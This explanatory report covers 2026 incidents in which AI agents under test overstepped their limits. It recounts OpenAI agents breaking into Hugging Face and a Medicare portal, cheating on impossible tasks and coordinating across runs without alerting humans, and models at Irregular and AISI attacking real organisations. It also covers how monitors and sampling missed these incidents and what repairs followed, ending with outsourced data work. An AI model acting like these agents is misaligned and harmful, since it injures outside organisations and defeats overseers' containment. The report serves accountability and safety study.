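In July 2026 OpenAI also published a post about a long-horizon model, built to work on a task for a long time. The company had paused internal use of the model and later restored it. Pausing internal use inconveniences staff but doesn't break a promise to customers, so it should be an easier decision than cancelling a launch.

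Deciding to restore a model can be harder than deciding to stop it. On 7 July, OpenAI had evidence that it had repaired one flaw, but this wasn't enough to justify restarting the tests. The people approving a restart also need to know why the model behaved as it did and what would make them stop it again.

One of OpenAI's models gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. It faced questions at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The ranges below allow for OpenAI having become aware on any date in August.

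| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's awareness | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From awareness to telling those affected | Same day | 10 to 40 days |
| From access to telling those affected | 9 days | 84 days |

The first interval measures how well OpenAI detected the problem, and the second depends on what people did once they knew. A company may need time to establish what happened and find the right official, but OpenAI told Hugging Face while its investigation was still at an early stage. An affected organisation can check its records and change its passwords before anyone has a full explanation.

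The hearing came 26 days after OpenAI told the government and 110 days after the access, so politicians could only examine the delay after the fact.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already planned or begun several changes when it published its report in August:

- It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in separate tests.
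- It is extending the monitoring of models' reasoning, with the aim of covering all work in which a model can use tools.
- It will test alignment in models it never intends to release.
- It is building a tool to stop every test of a given kind at once, and a system that ends a test if paged staff do not respond quickly.

The first change addresses the June decision most directly, because it would have required on-call staff who found the message board to escalate it, whether or not they thought the test was safe. Under the last change, silence would stop a test instead of letting it go ahead, which reverses the default of the Challenger teleconference.

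OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible but generous to the new system, because OpenAI improved its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next one may look different. The human warnings were valuable because they came even earlier, two to six weeks before the attack.

A stop order works only if the company knows where its models are running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped. On 29 July, they found another version and shut that down too.

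OpenAI also paused work several times. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's barriers failed again in September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, when an agent in another training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the company reacted to the warning. It stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

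That month OpenAI also proposed safety cases before training runs for the most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to begin. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

For the main model in the Hugging Face incident, a safety case might have claimed that agents could not reach the internet or communicate across separate runs. Reviewers could then have tested both claims, but they might still have missed the route the agents found, since a safety case depends on what its writers can imagine. The safety case would have been most useful in late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet and communicating across runs. If it had also required training to stop once either claim proved false, the team would have had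 clear grounds to demand a halt.

### A failure of organisation or of training?

The case for blaming the organisation rests on the warnings that did not lead to a halt, and OpenAI's investigation also supports it. After the attack, the company searched old training records and found that complex cheating had increased as training went on. It could have seen some of this earlier if it had monitored research the way it already monitored its coding agents.

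Training may be to blame for the agents' misbehavior. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by forbidden means, which made them more likely to do so again. It had also trained them to persist and to cooperate. In May, agents in an unrelated experiment had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, so the problem was not confined to one test.

The design of ExploitGym made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The remaining 700 made up 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

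(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI could have given the agents an honest way to finish an impossible task by letting them report that they were stuck and rewarding them for doing so. Better reporting between teams would not have given them this option.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task but usually continued. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Across roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools for their searches and may have missed some cases, but it seems clear that OpenAI could not count on its agents to report one another.

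Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. Similar behaviour at companies with different management suggests a common problem in how they train models. But the companies may also share an organisational problem, because all three work under similar competitive pressure.

The second message board is the strongest evidence that the two failures are connected. According to the technical report, the agents that created it had been in training while the first board and its route to the internet were available. If OpenAI had acted on the May sighting, it could have interrupted that training. Closing the first board would probably not have been enough on its own, because OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating came partly from legitimate teamwork training.

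Training best explains the hazard itself, while the organisation's mistakes best explain why it lasted long enough to harm Hugging Face. Better reporting could have kept the models from running again on 7 July, though it could not have made them trustworthy.

METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how training and working conditions produced them, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the models' training or OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so no outsider has yet published a test of either explanation.

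## Outside firms that test models

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that developers hire outside firms to test their models because outsiders bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system. Hiring an outside firm also splits each test between two companies. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems during tests at the same firm, Irregular, a three-year-old start-up with offices in Israel and the United States. The earliest known case went unnoticed for about seven months.

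### What each side brings to a test

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". As in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the models ran without their usual protections against misuse, so safety depended on the environment around them. The last column of the table is inferred from how the two sides divided the work.

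| Part of the test | Who supplied it at Irregular | What the other side took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer | What the model might try |
| Instructions | The developer, using a target that Irregular had invented | That they described the environment correctly |
| Simulated company and network | Irregular | That the network was sealed and the company fictional |
| Monitoring | Either could read the records | That the other would notice a problem |

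The developer and the testing firm need to agree on whether the model can reach the internet, which systems it may attack, whether the exercise has a solution, and who will stop a run that goes wrong. A developer can have clear answers in its own files and still be wrong about the test that the firm is running.

Internet access is especially easy to misunderstand because some tests need it. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's August account of the case, argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet too. An engineer who noticed an open connection could therefore have assumed the customer had asked for it.

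### An open connection that neither company knew about

Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines in Irregular's test environment could reach the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and states that neither knew about the open connection. In a few runs, Claude treated real organisations as part of the exercise and broke into their systems.

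Anthropic went looking for such cases only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | Anthropic planned a review of its own tests |
| 23 July | Anthropic found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet | Stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day |
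| 24 July, a Friday | Anthropic had identified three incidents | Told Irregular and the victims after the weekend |
| 27 July | Irregular learned of the incidents from Anthropic | Disabled the affected exercise and searched its records |
| 29 July | OpenAI learned from Irregular that its models had done something similar | Published an account on 4 August |
| 30 July | The public learned of Anthropic's incidents | Anthropic urged other developers to check their tests |
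| By 7 August | The public learned of Meta's incident | Meta promised a fuller account later |
| By 19 September | The public learned of Google's incident | |

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July thus led, eight days later, to news of another incident involving its own models. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers in late July. That is slightly misleading about Anthropic, which had itself told Irregular, but it means Google knew roughly seven weeks before the public did.

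Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The other two involved different models and different victims. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

These figures were too low. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. That raised the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

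Anthropic's July account was useful even though it left out one incident. If the company had waited until it was sure of the total, the public would have learned of the first three incidents at least several weeks later. Meta waited for more facts. It said only that its models had breached another organisation in a similar way, and promised a full retrospective, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to Meta, Irregular had wrongly allowed internet access and the model had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

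It is still unclear whether anyone saw a warning before 23 July. In August, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic about this, and also whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply had addressed none of these questions. Anthropic has said that neither company knew of the misconfiguration, but someone could still have seen odd traffic without understanding it, or the warning might not have reached the people who needed it, as happened at OpenAI in May.

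### One supplier, four customers

Developers use outside testers partly as an independent check on their own work. Four competitors relied on the same firm for that check, so the firm's mistake affected all of them, making this a common-cause failure. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), published before Google's disclosure, calls it a single point of failure in how companies test their most advanced models.

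Irregular had made a second mistake that also affected several developers. It had invented a company for an exercise about a malicious employee, but the name matched a real website, and the developers' models attacked that site. Each developer could see only its own runs, so only Irregular could notice that the same site was being attacked repeatedly.

Relying on one supplier has advantages too. Suppose that any supplier has a 5% chance of leaving its network open. If four developers use four separate suppliers, the chance that at least one of them is exposed is

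1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

If four customers use separate suppliers, each with an independent 5% chance of a fault, the chance that all four are exposed is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If they share a supplier, the chance that at least one is exposed and the chance that all four are exposed are both 5%. Sharing a supplier makes it less likely that any customer is exposed, but a fault in that supplier affects all four.

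A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. With separate suppliers, OpenAI would have had to wait for Anthropic's public post, and even then would not have known whether its own tester had made the same mistake. But a supplier can't warn anyone until somebody finds the fault, which took months in this case. Developers could reduce the risk by paying a second firm to inspect the first firm's environment before a large test, which would cost much less than repeating the test elsewhere.

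Nobody outside Irregular knows how far the fault spread. The Record asked in August whether it had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and the company declined to say. Google disclosed the following month that it had also been affected.

### Was it one issue or several incidents?

Irregular argued in its August post that the public disclosures all concerned "the same underlying issue" rather than materially separate incidents. It traced the issue to a single exercise, the one with the unfortunate company name.

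Anthropic's account contradicts Irregular's claim. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents happened in a different exercise with a different fictional scenario. Irregular's claim fits the name clash, which recurred at OpenAI and Meta, but not Anthropic's other two incidents. The open connection was the only fault common to all the incidents.

The right number of incidents to count depends on whose point of view is used. An engineer repairing the network has one fault to fix, but each company whose database a model has entered has had its own incident, whatever the cause, and may need to change passwords and tell its customers. Irregular wrote mostly from the engineer's point of view and did not give a total.

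In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also noticed that Irregular had given three explanations for the name clash: human oversight, the real website being little known, and people registering new domains all the time. Woodward thought that one of Irregular's remedies, checking names again before each run, would directly address only the last of these. He may be a little strict, since a more thorough second check could also find an old website that the first had missed.

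His complaint about verification is harder to answer. The post gave no dates for the repairs, named no one responsible for them, and included no test outsiders could use to judge them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called the post "full of excuses".

Irregular also wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". But if Constantin's dates are right, Google had known since July and had not yet disclosed anything. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular referred more accurately to "some of the relevant parties", but a reader could easily have concluded that three developers were involved instead of four.

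Irregular had some reason to be vague, since it works for competing companies and presumably has to keep their secrets. Publishing a full list of incidents may reveal something that a customer wanted to announce itself or keep private. NPR also describes the relationship between outside evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided, with possible conflicts of interest for the evaluators.

By November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, had told a conference that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). His account attributes the mistake to Irregular more clearly than Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" did.

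### The UK institute's own incident

AISI, the British government's testing body, had an incident in the same week of July. It ran 122 trials of seven models on two simulated networks, and deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the trials, models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model submitted malicious code to a public software project, and the volunteer who maintains the project refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

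| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Said there was no internet access | Set no explicit limits on using the internet |
| Known extent | Seven runs at Anthropic, no total for all customers | 10 runs of 122 |
| Who found it | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | AISI's security team, from unusual traffic |
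| Time to detection | About three months for the April incident, seven for January's | About three days |
| Time to containment | Same day, by Irregular's account | Within about an hour of the alert |

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the test began reading the model's transcript within minutes and soon found the submission to the software project. AISI then stopped every related run.

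AISI's security team and testers worked for the same organisation, so the people who saw the traffic could quickly ask the people who knew what the test allowed. Anthropic and Irregular lacked this advantage. In Irregular's case, one company ran the network and another had told the model that there was no internet, so someone who saw only the traffic might not have known that it contradicted the instructions.

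AISI also made mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it acknowledged that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. NASA's managers had similarly taken reassurance from earlier shuttle flights. AISI also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so that the exercise wrongly appeared to the model to be unsolvable within the rules. General security monitoring caught the problem, but it was not designed to watch a test in progress.

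AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. The report named the models, gave the number and dates of the actions, and disclosed AISI's own errors. Irregular's post included none of these details. But AISI was slower to warn a developer. OpenAI (2026) says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, whereas Irregular took two days to pass on Anthropic's news.

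The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating these cases as the same kind of failure will lead to the wrong fixes. Checking that the network was isolated would have prevented Irregular's incidents but would not have helped at AISI, where everyone knew the connection was open.

The models' behaviour contributed to both sets of incidents. AISI reports that some agents went outside the exercise even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that reading, and now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let it continue the task.

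Anthropic reached this view by rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 generally continued despite stronger signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Clearer instructions would therefore probably have helped a good deal with Opus 4.7 and less with Mythos 5. Even so, Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed.

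### Why spot checks miss rare incidents

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that for the rest, the company generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. These reviews could miss problems in the transcripts that weren't sampled.

Assume that the six runs from July's count were scattered at random among the 141,006. If a reviewer picks 1,000 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six is

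1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.042, or about 4%.

To have a 95% chance, the reviewer must pick a fraction f of all the runs such that

1 − (1 − f)⁶ = 0.95.

This gives f ≈ 0.39, or about 55,000 runs. Two of the three incidents each happened in only one run, so the chance that 55,000 runs would include all three is only about 13%.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who opens the right transcript will spot the problem. Irregular says the incidents usually came late, after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer who skimmed only the beginning would have seen an ordinary exercise.

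Random review works much better when misbehaviour is common. At AISI, 10 of the 122 runs went wrong, and a reviewer who read 20 at random would have had about an 85% chance of opening at least one of the ten. Irregular puts the rate in its own tests below one in 10,000.

Searching for a specific sign is far more efficient than reading at random, and Anthropic found the first three incidents that way in two days. But it knew what to search for only because OpenAI had just described a model reaching the internet. The search still missed the January incident, apparently because Anthropic never identified the runs involved as having internet access. If so, a larger sample from the same list would not have helped.

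Any review afterwards also comes too late to protect the victims, and the reviewer can only tell them what happened. In one of Anthropic's incidents, harmful software that Claude had published stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The seven runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so someone watching live would have had many chances to step in.

Irregular's schedule left little time to read transcripts. Its customers typically get results from thousands of simulations or more within 48 to 72 hours. A 34-hour run would take almost half of a 72-hour schedule. The firm set up the environment badly, but developers who want an answer in two or three days share some responsibility for how little checking there was.

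Live monitoring is difficult because a cybersecurity test is supposed to look like an attack. According to Irregular, existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions as suspicious. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before selling its services.

Elze has a point, at least for tests that are meant to be offline. Any connection outside the simulated network breaks the rules, so the monitor only has to detect one, not judge whether it looks malicious. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist, made a similar point in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), calling it a matter of "basic control measures". Monitoring is much harder when a test needs the internet, as AISI's did, because the monitor has to distinguish a harmless download from an attack on a stranger.

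Anthropic has since tested several monitors on its old incidents, and its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor used for after-the-fact reviews would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied too heavily on the model's own account of its surroundings. Testing on incidents that are already known probably overstates how well the live monitors work, as it does for OpenAI's monitors.

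### Repairs

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them, and had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced protections to commit to a set of rules:

- The tester keeps the environment off the internet by default, and verifies this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the environment before the real test begins.
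- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because models that face an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor watches the run, alerts a person if the model leaves the agreed scope, and ends the exercise.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet." An order stays valid however the network is configured, while the claim "You do not have internet access" was false. This wording removes one way for a misunderstanding between two companies to mislead the model.

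The first rule would have prevented all four known incidents at Anthropic if someone had carried it out properly. But it leaves verification to the tester, and in this case the tester had left the connection open. Anthropic promised in July to check its suppliers more rigorously. One easy way is for its own staff to try to reach an outside website from the test environment before handing over the model.

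Irregular has promised a clearer process for writing down each exercise's setup and assumptions and agreeing on them with the customer. This change addresses the original misunderstanding most directly, because the engineers who had left the connection open would have seen "internet access: none" in the shared record. Irregular also plans to recheck fictional names before every run, have people read more of the transcripts, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

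Running tests offline is sensible as an emergency measure, but it may make some tests less informative. Irregular itself argued that a simulated attack is less realistic without internet access. A developer could wrongly conclude from an offline test that a model is harmless and release it, and criminals could then use it online.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, another British government body. AISI chose to keep internet access available under tighter controls, introduced monitoring during tests, and reassessed how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October.

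OpenAI promised in August to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions, and how they report incidents to each other.

Most of what the public knows about these repairs comes from the companies making them. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. On 15 October, Anthropic also gave six METR staff access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

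METR does not appear to have published that investigation by early November. It has released two other pieces on Anthropic that readers might confuse with the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report and was written under older terms that let the company veto publication. The second, on Anthropic's use of AI in its research, came out on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is separate from the incident investigation. Irregular has promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no date, and does not appear to have published it either.

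### Contracts that cover the test environment

A contract for a security test usually specifies which systems the tester may attack and when it must report a problem. A commentary in SC Media argues that such contracts cover the individual job and neglect the equipment behind it. A customer could have a perfectly good contract with a supplier whose environment was faulty, and never hear about the fault because somebody else's test had exposed it. The commentary proposes three terms:

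| Term | What it would require | How it would apply to a case like Irregular's |
|---|---|---|
| A record of every run | The date, model, protections, targets, network settings and version of the environment | The supplier could list every run with an open connection |
| Notice of faults in the environment | A warning to every customer whose tests used the faulty setup, whoever found the fault | A small customer would hear as soon as a large one |
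| A right to ask later | A check of the customer's past runs against a fault discovered since | The customer would get a yes or no, with dates |

The third term depends on the first, because a supplier that kept no record of its network settings would have to reconstruct them from whatever logs survived, and might not succeed. The records also need to last. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so a supplier that deleted its records after 90 days would have had none from January left to check.

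Irregular told OpenAI promptly, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether a contract required it to. A small firm has good reason to keep a customer as large as OpenAI informed. A bank or hospital that had bought a single test would have less influence, so it would benefit more from a written right to be told.

Suppliers may object that such notices would expose one customer's problems to another, but they can largely avoid this by describing the fault and the affected dates without naming the customer whose test revealed it. The cost of keeping detailed records is a more serious objection, particularly for young firms, and customers would presumably pay for it in higher prices.

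The commentary is written from the buyer's side, so it leaves out a duty buyers should have, which is to tell the supplier promptly about suspected faults. Irregular couldn't fix the connection or warn anyone until a customer told it. Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July and identified the three incidents the next day, but did not notify Irregular until Monday 27 July. Any other customer's tests that ran in that environment over the weekend still had an open connection to the internet. A contract could require a customer that stops its own tests over a suspected containment fault to tell the supplier the same day, before it knows exactly what happened.

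## Data workers and other outsourced staff

Unlike the firms that test models, many of the people who write and rate training data do not know which developer they work for. Two or three other companies may separate them from the researchers who use their work, and each passes on only part of what it knows.

### From the developer to the worker

ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on professionals who train AI, describes how a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, found work through a chain of companies after losing her marketing work to AI. A recruiter called Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting from $45 an hour. The advertisement linked to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, where an AI program interviewed her. Before she could start, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software.

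She joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Her managers called the developer "the client". Work stopped two days after she began, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the project was over.

In a statement on Claude 3 quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic says that several data-work platforms are responsible for "engaging and managing data workers". These workers choose between a model's answers, score them against various criteria and attack the model to find safety weaknesses. For an earlier project, Anthropic's researchers hired raters themselves through crowdwork sites, with no supplier managing them.

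Google buys ratings of its Gemini chatbot from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, and from other suppliers. The total number of workers isn't public. The Nation (2025) reports that someone who had worked with GlobalLogic's raters estimated there were up to 12,000 across seven to ten contractors.

These accounts suggest the following pattern.

| Link | What goes down | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|
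| Developer and supplier | Guidelines, deadlines, changes of rule | Finished batches, quality scores, selected questions |
| Supplier and recruiter | The skills and numbers needed | Applicants |
| Supplier and worker | Tasks, time limits, the guidelines | Labels, scores, hours, screenshots, sometimes a question |

A worker's objection has to go through the supplier, which decides whether to forward it. The supplier has some reason not to, because a client may take frequent questions as a sign that the supplier doesn't understand the job.

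### How an unclear rule becomes a fault in a model

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to stop adding needless warnings to its answers. The developer's guideline tells raters to compare two answers and "mark down unnecessary warnings". The supplier receives 10,000 comparisons, of which 300 concern symptoms that need urgent care. Three people rate each comparison, and the majority decides.

One rater, a former nurse, compares two answers to a question about chest pain. One suggests rest and an antacid, and the other tells the user to call an ambulance. She prefers the second, but her colleagues have been marking such answers down, and the guideline doesn't define "unnecessary". Explaining the problem to the supplier would take her 20 minutes. The supplier pays per finished task and allows ten minutes for each, so she would lose the pay for two tasks. If she chooses the ambulance answer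 without asking, the other two raters will outvote her, and her agreement score, which affects whether she gets more work, will fall.

She starts to follow the others, and all three raters now choose the wrong answer on the 300 urgent comparisons.

Majority voting protects well against careless mistakes. If each rater independently gets 10% of the ordinary comparisons wrong, the majority is wrong on only

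3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The 300 wrong labels on urgent symptoms all push the model in the same direction, while the roughly 272 wrong labels among the other 9,700 are scattered across every subject. About 94% of the batch is correct. The raters also agree more often about chest pain than about holiday plans, so a quality score based on agreement is highest for the most dangerous part of the batch.

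The developer trains its model on these labels, and the model learns to leave out the ambulance. If raters also used the guideline to prepare the test questions, the model will pass the test. The result is then a common-cause failure, because the unclear rule has spoiled both the training and the test.

Correcting the labels later would take 900 new ratings, or 150 hours at ten minutes each. Spending 20 minutes on a question could have prevented this, but the rater would have lost that time while the developer saved the 150 hours.

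Consistent errors can last a long time. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) describes a long-standing mistake in a public heart disease dataset, whose documentation gave the wrong meaning for a chest pain code. Anyone who trusted the documentation would have repeated the mistake.

### Direct and indirect contact at IBM

In the example, the outcome depends on a question that the rater doesn't ask. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this. For about a year, two groups wrote test conversations for IBM that were meant to be difficult for a chatbot that answers from a set of documents. Seven in-house workers could message the researchers directly. Another 40 worked for an outside firm and communicated with the researchers only through its representative, who met them every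 week.

Reviewers accepted 87% of the in-house group's conversations and 69% of the outsourced group's. The real gap was probably wider, because the outside firm had already rejected 309 of its workers' 800 conversations before IBM reviewed a sample of the rest. If that sample was typical, only about 42% of the 800 were good enough:

(491 ÷ 800) × 0.69 ≈ 0.42.

The outsourced workers never sent the researchers any comments on the training materials. Yet many of the early faults in the outsourced workers' conversations came from difficulties that the in-house workers had already reported to the researchers.

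The study was not a controlled experiment, and the groups differed in other ways. IBM paid in-house workers by the hour, while outsourced workers earned money only for accepted conversations. Five of the seven in-house workers had at least five years' experience, whereas 16 of the 24 outsourced workers who answered a survey had less than three. The in-house workers also did the reviewing, so they judged their own group's work as well as that of strangers. These differences could explain much of the gap in acceptance rates. They explain less well why 40 people made no comments about the instructions, although being paid only for accepted conversations may have discouraged them from commenting.

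IBM's researchers used the in-house workers' comments to improve the instructions for everyone. Other developers could do the same by giving even a handful of workers direct contact with their researchers. Rosenthal and colleagues also recommend software that points out problems as people work. However, the outsourced workers, who had the least contact with the researchers, rated this substitute at 2.9 out of 5 for its effect on quality, while the in-house group rated it at 4.3.

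A supplier can pass on workers' questions effectively if the client makes an effort. The documentation for *SAM 3* (2025), a Meta model that picks out objects in images, describes weekly meetings with the supplier, a chat thread and a spreadsheet in which researchers answered the supplier's questions about ambiguous cases. The researchers kept adding such cases to the guidelines, and they report that repeat errors fell. IBM also held weekly meetings, so the written answers may explain the difference. Workers who missed a meeting can still consult a written answer when they meet the same case.

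### Data cascades

Researchers had described the wider problem before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI for fields such as health, farming and road safety in India, Africa and the United States. The title of their paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, comes from one of the interviews. They defined a data cascade as a series of compounding harmful effects that starts with a data problem. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a project.

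| Cause | Share reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The real world was messier than the training data | 54.7% | Weather moved traffic cameras, and the model missed violations |
| Developers didn't know the subject well enough | 43.4% | Wildlife patrollers disputed predicted poaching sites, and most real attacks turned out to be missing from the data |
| Developers and data collectors had different incentives | 32.1% | Over a quarter of doctors' recordings in one project were too short to use |
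| Organisations documented data poorly | 20.8% | A medical robotics team lost four months of data |

Differences in incentives matter most for outsourced work. Developers often asked nurses, farmers or patrollers to collect data on top of their usual jobs, without adequate extra pay. One health worker in India had stopped bothering about data quality because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data were good or bad. Some field workers made data up. Eight of the 14 participants in Africa described this kind of data cascade, compared with two of the 16 in the United States.

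Higher pay alone wasn't a reliable remedy, since it sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data. Explaining the requirements may work better, as the doctors who cut their recordings short hadn't known why the length mattered. In another project, data quality rose after the developers gave field workers a live display of it.

The most severe cascades took two or three years to appear, and by then the people who collected the data may have moved on. Simple records can help. One team studying marine life saved a large part of its dataset because someone had noted the time of a lunch break.

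The study shows that cascades happen in many kinds of project, but 92% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole industry, because the percentages come from developers' memories and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts. The findings may also not apply to large chatbots, which differ from systems such as one that watches for poachers. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) extends the subject to newer material, including data that models generate and judgements that models make about other models. If a developer replaces raters with a model, the model may apply an unclear rule just as consistently, and there may be nobody with relevant experience, such as a former nurse, to notice the problem.

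### Who gets the blame

A developer who receives an objection may mistake it for bad work and not act on it. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on 68 interviews with AI developers, who treated specialists such as farmers and radiologists as collectors of standardised data. When the data were poor, the developers blamed the specialists for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions.

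Some of that blame was probably fair, because field workers did sometimes invent data. But a radiologist who departs from the instructions may be right about the scan. A quality report doesn't distinguish the former nurse in the example from a careless rater, and the developer can only tell them apart by asking for her reasons.

The forms that workers fill in may not give them room to explain their answers. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an observational study of specialists who helped to design a language model. The developers valued the specialists' contributions, but the specialists felt that short written answers could not convey their reasoning about teaching.

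Engineers may also think that the data supply is somebody else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers often thought that they lacked the power or ability to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, or that doing so was not their job. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws the lesson that people who build one component may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

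OpenAI disclaimed responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of people who labelled traumatic text for ChatGPT, saying that a subcontractor employed them. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compared this with Nike's early response to criticism of its suppliers' sweatshops.

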